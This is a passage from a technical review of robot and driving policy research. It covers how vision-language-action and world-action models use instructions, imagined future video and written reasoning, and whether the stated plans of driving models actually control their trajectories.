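Failures that occur without any transplant are better evidence of stored movements. Grant and colleagues cite tests from *LIBERO-PRO*, a robustness benchmark, where moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from at least 92% to at most 38%. In their own tests of a long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. A model with a general method for finding objects should not show such a gap, though a planner with poor perception might.

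Editing π0.5 at a much earlier stage had a different effect. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in scenes that allow several tasks, and the robot completed a chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they then added one fixed set of numbers for that task to an early layer of the vision-language model, the robot succeeded in 113 episodes, compared with 6 after a random edit. The early layer apparently holds a goal that the rest of the network, still working normally, turns into a suitable movement. But π0.5 had already learned these tasks in these scenes, so the edit may have selected a stored movement instead.

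### An instruction that does not choose the object

If a goal inside the network can select a movement, a new instruction should be able to do so too. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two WAMs, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, on LIBERO-Object, where each scene normally goes with one target. They also tested the VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

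| Test | Policy | Tried for the requested object | Tried for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

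The policies nearly always targeted the object that had been paired with the scene in training. The two WAMs did this too, even though they had learned to predict video.

However, the policies did use language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for many goals, so a policy needs the instruction to identify the task, whereas on LIBERO-Object a policy can usually succeed without the instruction.

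The researchers also converted the activity at intermediate layers directly into actions and measured how much these actions changed with the instruction. They changed most when the instruction was a random sentence, less when it named another visible object, and least when it named an object that wasn't there. Linear probes could identify the newly requested object from the activity with high accuracy, even though the robot still picked up the old one. Jiang and colleagues use the term "grounding gap" for this case, in which the information is present but does not control the choice of object.

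In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and altered the instruction by substituting a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, or deleting the instruction.

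To find out where the change mattered, they ran the model on the altered instruction but restored one layer's activity to what the original instruction had produced. They measured how much closer this brought the model's output to the demonstrated action. A large improvement means the layer carries information that affects the action.

Both models reacted little to more general wording or to absent objects, but strongly to missing instructions and most of all to reversed directions. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were strongest in early layers that receive information from the vision-language model. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Reversing a direction had a large effect on GR00T N1.7's action but barely changed its overall pattern of activity. A small difference in activity can therefore affect the action more than a large one, which is another reason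 not to judge how important information is by how easily a probe can read it.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two studies do not necessarily disagree about how much words matter. Changing "left" to "right" had a strong effect in Wulff and Cangelosi's study, while asking for another object rarely redirected the robot in the other. Wulff and Cangelosi used long tasks in which the instruction may be the only way to tell which of two plates to use. They also measured how far the action differed from a recorded one, and it can differ because the arm is going to the other plate or because it is moving badly. They note that their tests show whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

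On other points, the results are consistent. Wulff and Cangelosi found GR00T N1.7 more sensitive to nouns and π0.5 more sensitive to verbs. Jiang and colleagues also found that replacing the nouns with random ones reduced performance more for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5 in all four LIBERO suites. Both teams found that naming absent objects usually does little harm, although this depends on the task.

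Researchers disagree about where the instruction loses its influence. Grant and colleagues could classify the type of instruction from π0.5's activity with 99.3% accuracy, and they place the fault later, in the part that generates actions. Jiang and colleagues found that attention from the word for the new target can stay on the original object in the image. That would place the fault earlier, when the network should link the word to the right object.

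High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network has found the requested object in the image, because the object's name is part of the input and the probe may be recovering only that. A better test would train a probe to predict the requested object's position, using scenes in which the objects' positions vary. If the probe gave the right position while the arm went elsewhere, the fault would have to lie at a later stage.

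### Wrong scene, stored movement or narrow training

The transplant results have at least three possible explanations. π0.5 may compute a movement for the scene in view, in which case the transplant carried a finished plan into the wrong scene. It may instead recognise a familiar scene and retrieve a memorised trajectory. Or narrow fine-tuning may have trained a more capable model to rely on the scene alone. This last explanation concerns where the behaviour came from, so it is compatible with either of the others.

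The physical arm reached for displaced objects, which a single memorised trajectory per task can't explain, but a stored rule linking an object's position to a movement could. The evidence for narrow fine-tuning is stronger. Policies depend on the instruction much more in LIBERO-Goal, where they needed it during training, than in LIBERO-Object. Jiang and colleagues also found that the networks' activity was grouped by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards.

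Grant and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning by cutting the number of demonstrations from 1,693 to 168. The transplant still overrode the new task in all 54 episodes. But the demonstrations covered the same tasks, so the cut did not test the effect of variety, and overwriting the last two layers would determine the output regardless of how the policy had been trained. They suggest, but did not run, a test that shifts the entire simulated world to see whether the movement is tied to the workspace or to the positions of objects relative to each other. That would clarify which coordinates the network uses, but not how it arrived at the movement.

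A more decisive experiment would fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained policy on equal numbers of demonstrations. In one set, each scene would always have the same layout and target, while in the other, layouts and targets would vary independently. Researchers would record each copy's activity in a layout new to both, then transplant it into an early layer of the action expert after moving the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. The later layers would still have access to the current images.

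The arm's destination would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the network had memorised trajectories, the arm should go to a position from its training, even during the recording. If the transplant carried a movement worked out for the recorded scene, the arm should go to the object's position in that scene, a position that appeared in no demonstration. If the network combines a goal with what it sees, the arm should go to the object's current position. If only the copy with varied training reached the current position, narrow fine-tuning would be responsible for the other copy's failure to do so.

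Even if the arm reaches the right place, the model might be following a stored rule. Researchers could test for planning with a task in which a later step affects an earlier one, such as picking up a mug to put on a shelf or hang on a hook. Hanging it requires a grip that leaves the handle free. Before the arm reaches the mug, researchers could change only the network's internal representation of the destination, using a mug and hook that were not paired in the demonstrations. If the network works backwards from the destination, the grip should change.

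## Whether robots need to predict the future while acting

Any predictions a vision-language-action model (VLA) makes stay in its internal activity, whereas many world-action models (WAMs) generate a short video of the task before the robot moves, which takes time. If the robot acts equally well without the video, prediction helped only during training. Worse performance would mean that the forecast helps while the robot is acting.

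### From imagined video to movement

Most WAMs start from a video generator trained on a huge amount of web footage. Developers add a smaller network, the action expert, and train both on robot demonstrations. Each example contains a camera image, an instruction, the chunk of actions that followed, and the frames the camera recorded during those actions.

Both parts learn by flow matching. Let y be the correct answer, either the action chunk or a compressed form of the future frames. Training mixes y with random noise ε,

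yₜ = (1 − t) × y + t × ε,

and the network has to output ε − y, the direction from the answer to the noise. The total error is the action error plus λ times the video error, where λ sets how much the video counts. When the robot acts, the model starts from pure noise (t = 1) and works back to a clean answer (t = 0) in about ten steps.

Video-first WAMs finish the video before the action expert infers the actions from it, while joint WAMs refine both side by side. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, describe both designs with one formula for the probability of an action chunk a, given an image o and an instruction l:

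p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, l, v) dv

The integral covers every possible future video v, but in practice the model generates one video and acts on it.

Most of the delay comes from the video, because a few frames contain far more numbers than a chunk of actions and go through a larger network. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that refined video and actions together took 286.9 milliseconds per chunk, while a version that ran the video network once instead of ten times took 74.7. The difference implies that each pass over the future frames takes about 24 milliseconds, so ten passes account for about 236 of the 287. The doorway robot would travel 29 centimetres while the slower model computed one chunk.

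### Removing the imagined future

Yuan and colleagues designed Fast-WAM to separate the effect of training on video from the effect of generating it. Fast-WAM learns to predict future frames, but during training its action expert receives only the features of the current image. The action expert therefore never learns to use future frames, and the model can skip generating them at run time without removing an input it was trained on. The video network processes the current image once, and the action expert generates a chunk of actions from the resulting features.

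Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants that used the same video generator (5 billion parameters) and action expert (1 billion) and were trained as similarly as possible. They tested all four on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Variant | Future video in training | Future video at run time | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | none | 97.6% | 91.8% |
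| Joint | yes | alongside the actions | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Video first | yes | before the actions | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| No video training | no | none | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Removing the video at run time made little difference on average, but removing it from training lowered performance by 4 points on LIBERO and 8 on RoboTwin.

The team also trained the models on 60 hours of demonstrations of a real robot folding towels. The variant without video training succeeded only 10% of the time and took longest. Among the others, the video-first variant succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished sooner than it did. π0.5, pretrained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded more often and finished sooner than all of them.

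Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce each chunk of 32 actions, while the video-first variant took 810. At 50 Hz, a chunk would last 640 milliseconds, so a robot running the slower model would use up each chunk before the next was ready.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly through the representations it produces during training. If so, a WAM resembles amortised planning.

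Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In RoboTwin, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 94% of trials, compared with 51% for the joint variant and 54% for the video-first one. But it moved a stapler onto a pad in only 71%, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two, respectively. A more serious limitation is that the test conditions resembled the training data. Half of the RoboTwin trials took place in heavily randomised scenes, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations.

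### Unfamiliar scenes and scarce demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings. Their two models differed only in whether the action expert could read the future frames. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the joint model scored 97.8% and Fast-WAM 96.9%. The gap widened when the researchers changed the conditions:

- On LIBERO-Plus, which alters things like the camera position, lighting, background and wording of the instruction, the joint model scored 67.7% and Fast-WAM 53.8%.
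- With 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50, the scores were 97.0% and 88.5%.
- On whole groups of tasks withheld from training, both models nearly always failed, with 6.3% and 2.1%.
- When the video networks could also train on videos of the withheld tasks, without any record of the actions, the joint model reached 69.9% and Fast-WAM only 5.9%.

The last result is the most informative because both video networks had seen the new tasks, but only the joint model could turn what it had learned into movement. Its action expert had presumably learned from other tasks how to produce a predicted change in the scene, so it could follow a video of a new task. Fast-WAM's action expert had never learned to use such a video.

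Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, found that more demonstrations narrow the gap. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, their joint model scored 64.1% and their version of Fast-WAM 56.0% with 100 demonstrations per task. With 1,000, the scores were 78.8% and 76.3%. This is consistent with training gradually storing what the joint model computes as it acts. On LIBERO-Plus, they measured a gap of about 10 points.

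Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in *iWAM*. They trained models on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 real scenes, and tested them in places not in those recordings. In simulation, a video-first model succeeded in 96.7% of trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On a real arm, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. When Fast-WAM had to put three blocks into a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. In some trials it missed a grasp and then reached for an unrelated object.

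A robot can also do well in new places without predicting the future. π0.5 scored 65.0% in the same DROID simulation, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests it scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, more than any of the WAMs. Its pretraining on robot data probably included more conditions like those in the tests. However, it scored only 9.4% on the withheld LIBERO tasks.

A generated video also doesn't help with every change. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, where objects start in new positions, Kapoor and colleagues found that the video-first model scored 10.9% and Fast-WAM 10.5% when the video network and the action expert were trained separately. An action expert can evidently fail to reach an object in a new place even with a video to guide it.

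### How much of the future is enough

Predicting at run time helps even when the predicted video isn't sharp. Zhou and colleagues took their trained joint model and stopped refining the video early, while the action expert ran as usual. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model beat Fast-WAM by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test, with a single pass of the video network, when the future frames were still pure noise. The nine remaining passes added at most 1.8 points.

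The network still makes a rough prediction in this single pass. Its training target is ε − y. When the input contains no trace of y, the best guess at y is the average of the futures that could follow from the current image and instruction.

Extra computation alone can't account for the gain. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version with zeros in place of the noise, its success rate on withheld tasks with video was 9.8%, compared with 97.2% with noise. The video generator had learned to predict from noisy frames and had no training on blank ones, so the noise apparently triggers its predictions.

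Zhou and colleagues used this finding to build Simple-WAM, which makes one pass over pure noise and does the same in half of its training examples. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, about 12 points above the joint model, and took only 12.7 milliseconds longer per chunk than Fast-WAM. They suggest that an unfamiliar camera view corrupts a generated video but not pure noise, which has no content to corrupt.

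An average of possible futures is useful only if those futures are similar. If half the demonstrators steered left of a box and half steered right, the average shows neither route clearly. Kapoor and colleagues found that one pass from random noise worked as well as a full video on LIBERO-PRO, but succeeded less than 3% of the time in the DROID simulation. Demonstrations vary much more in DROID than in LIBERO, and the difference between randomly generated and demonstrated futures was over ten times larger.

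Random noise also makes training harder because the generated future might show the robot going right of the box while the demonstrated actions go left, which gives the action expert contradictory examples. Kapoor and colleagues found that the action expert learned poorly from random futures even when the video network generated them in full.

Their method, iWAM, avoids this by using the fact that flow matching pairs each future with specific noise. They train the video network to convert a future to its noise, or the noise back to the future, in a single pass. For each demonstration, the network finds the noise that belongs to the recorded future, then begins converting that noise back. The action expert takes the network's activity during this return pass as input, so a future showing leftward motion is always paired with leftward actions. When the robot acts, the system draws random noise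 and runs the return pass once.

iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials, close to the 96.7% of the video-first model. On the real arm, a version with a faster action expert scored 85.0%, compared with 80.0% for the video-first model. That version's latency was about a sixth of the video-first model's. Each task had 20 trials, so the small differences between these two methods are uncertain, but Fast-WAM's deficit is far too large to be chance.

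### Compact codes and occasional glances

Li and colleagues replaced the imagined video with a sequence of codes. Their system, LAWA, uses a separate network that first learns to compress the change from one video frame to the next into a few codes from a fixed list, while a decoder learns to rebuild the next frame from them. Training also includes outlining hands and grippers, which steers the codes towards the parts of the scene where something is being manipulated. LAWA then generates future codes alongside its actions, without generating the frames.

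Li and colleagues tested whether LAWA uses the codes by corrupting them as the robot acted. On RoboCasa, random noise cut the success rate from 80.8% to 52.2%, and putting the codes in the wrong order cut it to 56.4%. The robot therefore depends on the codes' order as well as their content, although scrambled codes may also hurt performance simply because the network wasn't trained on them. Part of LAWA's performance comes from additional video filmed from a person's viewpoint. Without that video, it scored 2 to 3 points below the joint model.

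*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) keeps the predicted image but generates it less often. The model predicts a single frame about three seconds ahead, which for the doorway robot is just far enough to show the view from the doorway. A background process generates the frame while the robot moves, and the robot uses it for about four 0.8-second chunks, each of which takes 48 milliseconds to compute.

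As the robot acts, the moment shown in the imagined frame gets closer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the action expert with frames from zero to three seconds ahead, and gave it the interval each time. On 24 kitchen tasks in unfamiliar layouts, the model scored 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for a version trained without the imagined frame. Frames 1.4 seconds ahead gave only 66.3%, probably because too little changes in that time.

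Blanking out the imagined frame in a trained model lowered success from 71.5% to 61.6%. Training had left the frame out in 10% of cases, so the network had some experience of acting without it. Giving the network the right frame but the wrong interval lowered success to 61.8%. These results are good evidence that the imagined frame influences the movement. Image quality mattered little here too, since one refinement step worked about as well as ten.

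The table compares the approaches. The meaning of "unfamiliar" varies by study: Li and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus; Zhou and colleagues changed the lighting, layouts and backgrounds in tests on real robot arms; Kapoor and colleagues used new scenes in the DROID simulation; and GlanceWAM was tested in new kitchens.

| Source and familiar test | Future computed at run time | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar (%) | Latency per chunk |
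|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, RoboTwin | none (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | not tested | 190 ms |
| | video first | 91.3 | not tested | 810 ms |
| Li and colleagues, RoboCasa | none (Fast-WAM) | 76.3 | 60.0 | 196.5 ms |
| | video alongside actions | 78.8 | 70.4 | 593.1 ms |
| | compact codes (LAWA) | 80.8 | 74.4 | 338.5 ms |
| Zhou and colleagues, real arms | none (Fast-WAM) | 87.6 | 25.2 | 62.0 ms |
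| | video alongside actions | 87.0 | 68.3 | 286.9 ms |
| | one pass over noise (Simple-WAM) | 85.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 ms |
| Kapoor and colleagues, LIBERO | none (Fast-WAM) | 96.9 | 9.2 | lowest of the three |
| | video first | 98.5 | 96.7 | about 6 times iWAM's |
| | one pass (iWAM) | 99.0 | 93.3 | slightly above Fast-WAM's |
| Wang and colleagues, LIBERO | one frame, in the background (GlanceWAM) | 99.0 | 72.2 | 48 ms |

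Only comparisons within a group are reliable, because the teams used different hardware, software and tests. Fast-WAM's latency alone ranges from 62 to 197 milliseconds. The real-arm scores include partial credit for completing some steps of a task.

In GlanceWAM's main simulated tests, the simulator stopped while the model generated each imagined frame, which takes 479 milliseconds with ten steps, so the success rates don't reflect that delay. In a test with overlapping computation, success changed by only half a point. On real arms, GlanceWAM ran without pausing and averaged 79.2% success, compared with 48.0% for Fast-WAM. But the objects in these tests mostly stay still until the robot touches them. If someone moved the box in front of the doorway robot, the imagined frame could mislead it for up to three seconds, although each new chunk also uses the current camera image.

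### Erasing information about the future

Fast-WAM may do worse in unfamiliar conditions because its network contains no useful forecast, or because it contains one that the action expert doesn't use. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by comparing Fast-WAM's internal activity with that of a copy trained only on actions. Linear probes predicted coming changes in the scene more accurately from Fast-WAM's activity than from the copy's, especially in the deeper layers, so training on video had added information about the future.

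They then erased some of that information and watched what happened to the actions:

1. From the coming change in the scene, they subtracted whatever the demonstrated action and the robot's own state could explain. They call the remainder the residual future.
2. They identified the directions in the video network's activity that carried the residual future.
3. They removed those directions from the features that the action expert reads, in four consecutive layers at a time. The video network itself ran as before.
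4. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions along which the activity varied by a similar amount.
5. They compared the resulting change in the actions with the change caused by starting from different noise.

After the erasure, a probe could no longer recover the residual future from those features. But the erasure changed Fast-WAM's actions less than changing the noise did, and about as much as the random erasure did. The action expert barely used the information about the future that was available to it.

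The same team built RelayWAM, which adds a few layers that carry information from the deeper half of the video network to the action expert. It doesn't generate future frames when it acts. Erasing the residual future strongly affected RelayWAM's actions, mainly around layers 12 to 20 of its 30. RelayWAM scored 72.0% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM.

To test whether the added layers helped only by giving the action expert a better view of the present, Wang and colleagues trained models with and without the layers, and with and without future video. Training on future video raised LIBERO-Plus success by 5.2 points without the layers (from 46.3% to 51.5%) and by 15.6 points with them (from 56.4% to 72.0%). The layers helped even without future video, but they also tripled the gain from training on it.

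The erasure experiment provides weaker evidence about plans than about forecasts. A plan to go left of the box mostly concerns the robot's own upcoming movements, and the researchers deliberately excluded from the erasure whatever those movements explain. They erased only additional knowledge, such as where a pushed box will end up. The action expert could also have recovered some of this knowledge from the other 26 layers. The same procedure strongly affected RelayWAM, which shows that the test can detect the use of a forecast, but RelayWAM's added layers may concentrate the information and make it easier to erase.

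Still, the result fits the failure to learn from video of new tasks. Fast-WAM's video network could learn what a new task looks like, but its action expert could not reliably use that information. The "grounding gap" in VLAs is similar, because a probe could identify the requested object from the network's activity even while the arm reached for a different one.

### Stored answers and fresh predictions

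Yuan and colleagues' claim holds in the conditions they tested. In situations similar to the training data, a policy can use good responses stored in its weights, and predicting the future again at every step adds little. In less familiar situations, the stored responses often fail, and policies that compute something about the future as they act usually do much better. The doorway robot could turn left at a familiar box without a forecast, but it might need one in a strangely lit building.

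The researchers explain this advantage in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to language models that answer better when they spend more computation on a problem. On that view, generating a future is a kind of thinking, and iWAM compresses much of the work into one pass. Zhou and colleagues' test with zeros suggests the advantage comes more from access to knowledge, because a pass of the same size barely helped when it didn't prompt the video generator to predict. RelayWAM also supports this explanation, because it improved greatly without processing any future frames.

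The video generator's forecasts also come from stored weights. It was trained on far more scenes than the action expert was, so its forecasts may remain accurate in situations where the action expert's learned responses fail. Predicting at run time would then let the robot draw on that broader training, and a single pass can do this without extended search.

Researchers could separate the explanations by removing footage of one kind of object from the video generator's training while keeping it in the robot demonstrations, and doing the reverse for another kind. If predicting the future helps because it draws on broader experience, it should help with objects that appear only in the video generator's training and do little for those that appear only in the demonstrations. If it helps because of the extra computation, it should help with both.

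### One imagined future is not a choice

None of these systems compares one imagined future with another, so randomly sampled noise may decide whether the robot passes left or right of the box, as can also happen with action chunks.

The lack of comparison matters most when the likely future is bad. If most demonstrators went through the first doorway but the robot has just found it locked, a WAM may still predict video of the robot passing through, because such scenes usually continue that way, and then produce the matching movements. Making the video more detailed would not correct this mistake.

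Kapoor and colleagues describe, but leave for future work, an extension of iWAM that would actually compare possible futures. The robot would draw several sets of noise, run one pass on each, score the futures they represent with a value function, and act on the best. The passes could run in parallel, so this might not take much longer than a single pass. The value function would have to give the locked doorway a low score, and it could fail in unfamiliar places just as a stored action can.

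## Whether plans written before a movement control it

Some robot policies describe the future in words instead of images, writing down what they are about to do before they do it. Anyone can read such a plan without training a probe. But a policy could write one plan and carry out a different movement, so the text is good evidence of planning only if it affects what the robot does.

### Reasoning in words before acting

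The standard method is embodied chain-of-thought, which *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced. Large language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps. The language models inside VLAs are smaller and do this poorly when only prompted to, so the paper trained a VLA on worked examples, using other pretrained models to add reasoning to existing robot recordings. The VLA learned to output the reasoning before the action.

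A trace for a kitchen task might look like this, adapted from an example by Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*:

- Task: put the corn in the pot.
- Plan: move to the corn, grasp and lift it, move to the pot, let go.
- Subtask: the corn is not grasped yet, so move to the corn.
- Objects: pixel coordinates for the corn and the pot.
- Movement: the corn is below the gripper, so move down.
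- Action: numbers for the motors.

The annotations describe what a demonstrator went on to do and list no alternatives, so the network can learn to write such annotations without comparing different ways of doing the task.

Writing a plan also takes time. Chen and colleagues' reasoning policy took 1 to 1.2 actions a second, compared with at least 3.5 for a standard VLA of the same design. At 1 metre per second, the doorway robot would travel most of a metre for every trace. The threefold difference understates the slowdown, because the reasoning policy ran on a data-centre chip with optimised software. Without the optimisation, on the consumer graphics card that ran the standard VLA, it took only 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second.

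### Whether the robot needs the words when it acts

Chen and colleagues tested three explanations for why written reasoning helps. Learning to write the reasoning may improve how the network represents the scene, for example by making it encode where the corn is. The text may make training easier, since the right action is easier to learn from "move down" than from an image. Or the extra text may help only by giving the network more computation before it acts.

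They trained several variants to separate these explanations:

- In reasoning pre-training, the network first learns to write the reasoning and then learns to act without it.
- In co-training, it learns both at once, from separate examples.
- In reasoning dropout, it learns to write the reasoning and then act, but some examples leave the reasoning out, so the policy can also act without it.
- In scaffolding, it reads the correct reasoning in some training examples but never learns to write it.
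- With thinking tokens, meaningless filler takes the place of the reasoning.

The researchers tested all the variants on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on harder versions with moved objects and added clutter. They also tested the best variants on a real robot arm, using tasks from BridgeData V2, a varied collection of robot recordings.

| Training | Text written at run time | LIBERO-90 | Average with harder versions | Real arm |
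|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | reasoning | 90.8% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | none | 89.4% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | none | 87.1% | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Co-training | none | 84.2% | 69.3% | not tested |
| Scaffolding | none | 84.1% | 70.3% | not tested |
| Standard VLA | none | 82.0% | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Thinking tokens | filler | 78.9–79.8% | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

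Filler lowered success, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit, at least for the 1-billion-parameter model used in simulation. Most of the gain on LIBERO-90 came from learning to write the reasoning, and the dropout policy did about equally well whether or not it wrote anything at run time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 90 tasks vary so little that the network can memorise the reasoning. If so, this is another case of amortised planning, like the WAMs that perform almost as well in familiar scenes when they skip the imagined video.

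Writing at run time mattered more on the real arm, where the tasks were more varied. Without it, the dropout policy more often picked the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target stood on a raised surface, full reasoning succeeded in 58.3% of trials and dropout in 25%. Pre-training also overtook dropout, but with only about 111 trials per policy, the 9-point difference could be chance. The 17-point gap between full reasoning and dropout is less likely to be.

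Even so, the movements can't depend on every line of the text. In some of the traces Chen and colleagues show, the policy's text included wrong or imaginary details, and the policy still completed the task. To find out whether the stated plan controls the movement, researchers have to change the plan and see what the robot does.

### Driving without reasons or cameras

Researchers have made such changes mainly in driving models, where deadlines are strict because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second. A driving VLA typically writes a description of the scene and a decision, then outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds. Developers often present the text as an explanation of the trajectory.

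Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments of real driving. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 wrote the dataset's reasoning after receiving the human driver's actual trajectory and a detailed description of the scene. The researchers then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving different information out of the input. The full input included images and text describing the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal.

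| Information in training | Similarity to the human driver | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning and all text inputs | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and all text inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| All text inputs, no images or reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, reasoning and text inputs without the recent path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning, no text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 |

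The scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving. Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the cameras, barely changed the scores. Removing the text inputs lowered them much more.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the trajectory. But the test can hardly show the value of reasoning about the scene, because a driving model that can't see the scene scores as well as one that can. Over three seconds, a car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be. Momentum causes the same problem for probes of a robot's future position.

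Their tests on trained models are more informative. When they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its scores fell by at most 0.2 points. They also mirrored the car's recent path while keeping its current motion the same, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected from this test, the model still wrote correct reasons for going one way and then output a trajectory going the other. This is strong evidence that a model's trajectory can contradict its written reasoning, although the test used a false input that a real car would rarely receive.

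Reinforcement learning didn't repair the connection between the reasoning and the trajectory. Song and colleagues rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correctly formatted answer, but no reward depended on whether the trajectory agreed with the reasoning.

### Changing the stated decision

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four existing models (AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5) and measured how far the trajectory moved. They point out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one model's trajectory depends on its own text. Scores can also miss a change in trajectory, since a different trajectory can score equally well.

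Any change in wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

They deleted the text, replaced it with filler, or changed the decision in one of three ways, such as turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average shift in metres over the whole trajectory.

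| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
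| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was missing or meaningless than when its decision was changed. They apparently need some text in its usual place, but its content matters less.

Alpamayo-1.5 is the clear exception. All three changes to the written decision moved its trajectory, by 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text had almost no effect. This would make sense if the text usually repeats what the model can work out from the cameras but still affects the trajectory when the two disagree. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to rewritten decisions. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5 but lacks its reinforcement learning stage, which may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory. The measurements record only how far a trajectory moved, not in which direction, so they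 don't show that the car did what the new text described.

Manalu and colleagues also examined the models' unedited output. They selected scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked on which side its trajectory ended. The trajectory matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. AutoVLA's text therefore described its movement best, even though the stated decision hardly controlled that movement. The model that responded most to its text often didn't move as described.

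AutoVLA's accuracy could have a common cause, such as the driving instruction it receives, since an instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a left turn even if neither affects the other. The Alpamayo figures may understate how well the models' movements match what they write. These models often write about small movements, such as nudging left around a stopped truck. On a road that bends right, the car could make that movement and still end up to the right of where it was heading. Measuring the trajectory against the centre of the lane would be fairer.

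Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model's text had given as the reason. The text no longer mentioned the object, so it did depend on the scene. But in one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while its trajectory stayed about the same.

### Five contradictory reasons, one trajectory

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report a result for Alpamayo-1.5 that seems to conflict with this. In a scene where a car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five incompatible versions: faster acceleration, a left turn, a right turn, an emergency stop at a red light, and caution because of a pedestrian. Alpamayo-1.5 produced nearly identical trajectories for all five. OpenREAD, another driving model, did the same, but its trajectories began to spread out when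 the researchers hid the camera images.

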